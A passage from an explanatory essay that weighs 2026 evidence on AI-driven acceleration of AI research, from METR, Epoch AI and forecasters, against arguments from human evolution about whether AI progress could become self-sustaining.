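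The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

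Progress can also accelerate for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling at Anthropic comes on top of most of the earlier speedup.

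A doubled pace means that research effort has recently grown faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. It doesn't establish that r is above 1, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, and the test that r describes holds both fixed. The kind of work AI has taken over also matters. If AI made half of the work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would go twice as fast, but it couldn't go any faster until AI took on some of the remaining half.

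Experiments suggest that AI helps much more with some kinds of research than others. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either a newer or an older AI model. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the older-model group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot, and the task had a clear measure of success.

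In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI models a more open-ended problem, which was to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The test covered only one method, but the result suggests that inventing new approaches was still a bottleneck for the models tested.

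Whether progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on the capability measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further on particular tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. METR estimated that loss at OpenAI had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in the previous few years, without an equal acceleration in capabilities.

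Researchers can't agree on one curve of AI improvement even with complete test results for every generation of models, and palaeontologists have only skulls and tools to work from. Kaplan's data support the view that better methods matter a lot, since most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 training operations.

### How much weight evolution should still have

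Direct evidence has already led some forecasters to change their predictions substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. None of the forecasting methods they list uses human evolution.

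The new forecasts could easily be wrong, since they depend heavily on one company's redacted data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls it a naive extrapolation to say that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. But METR's evidence is at least about the process forecasters want to predict.

The evidence from evolution counts mainly against the view that each gain takes ten times as much effort as the last. If we apply that view to AI and treat each doubling of efficiency as a gain, r (the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research) is about 0.3. Progress sustains itself only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. We can't tell from the fossil record whether the factor is 1.5 or 3, because we have no scale for measuring when a hominin's ability had doubled.

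AI data already make the tenfold view hard to defend. If it were right, cumulative research would have to grow about eightfold a year to produce even Patel and Han's 1.9-fold annual gain, and nearly 400-fold a year to produce Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain.

A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the evolutionary evidence. Suppose forecasters consider three possibilities for how much more research each doubling takes than the last. One is a tenfold increase, and the other two are milder. The forecasters judge the hominin record to be five times as likely under either of the milder two as under the tenfold increase.

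| Research needed for each doubling | Without AI data: before → after considering evolution | With AI data: before → after considering evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the last or more | 20% → 5% | 2% → 0.4% |
| Two to ten times the last | 40% → 48% | 49% → 50% |
| Less than twice the last | 40% → 48% | 49% → 50% |

The starting percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Evidence from human evolution would raise the estimated chance of self-sustaining progress by about eight percentage points for someone who knew nothing about AI research, but by less than one point for someone who had already used the AI data to dismiss the tenfold view. Doubts about whether returns to mutations resemble returns to research would reduce both figures.

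People who expect current AI methods to stall should give more weight to the evidence from evolution. If researchers had to build something much more like an animal brain, recent trends in efficiency would be a poor guide, and the similarity between chimpanzee and human brains would matter more. Once such a system could learn as well as a chimpanzee, Yudkowsky's cake-and-icing argument would give good reason to expect human-level ability fairly soon afterwards. Even then, most of a takeoff would happen beyond human-level ability, and the hominin record stops at *Homo sapiens*.
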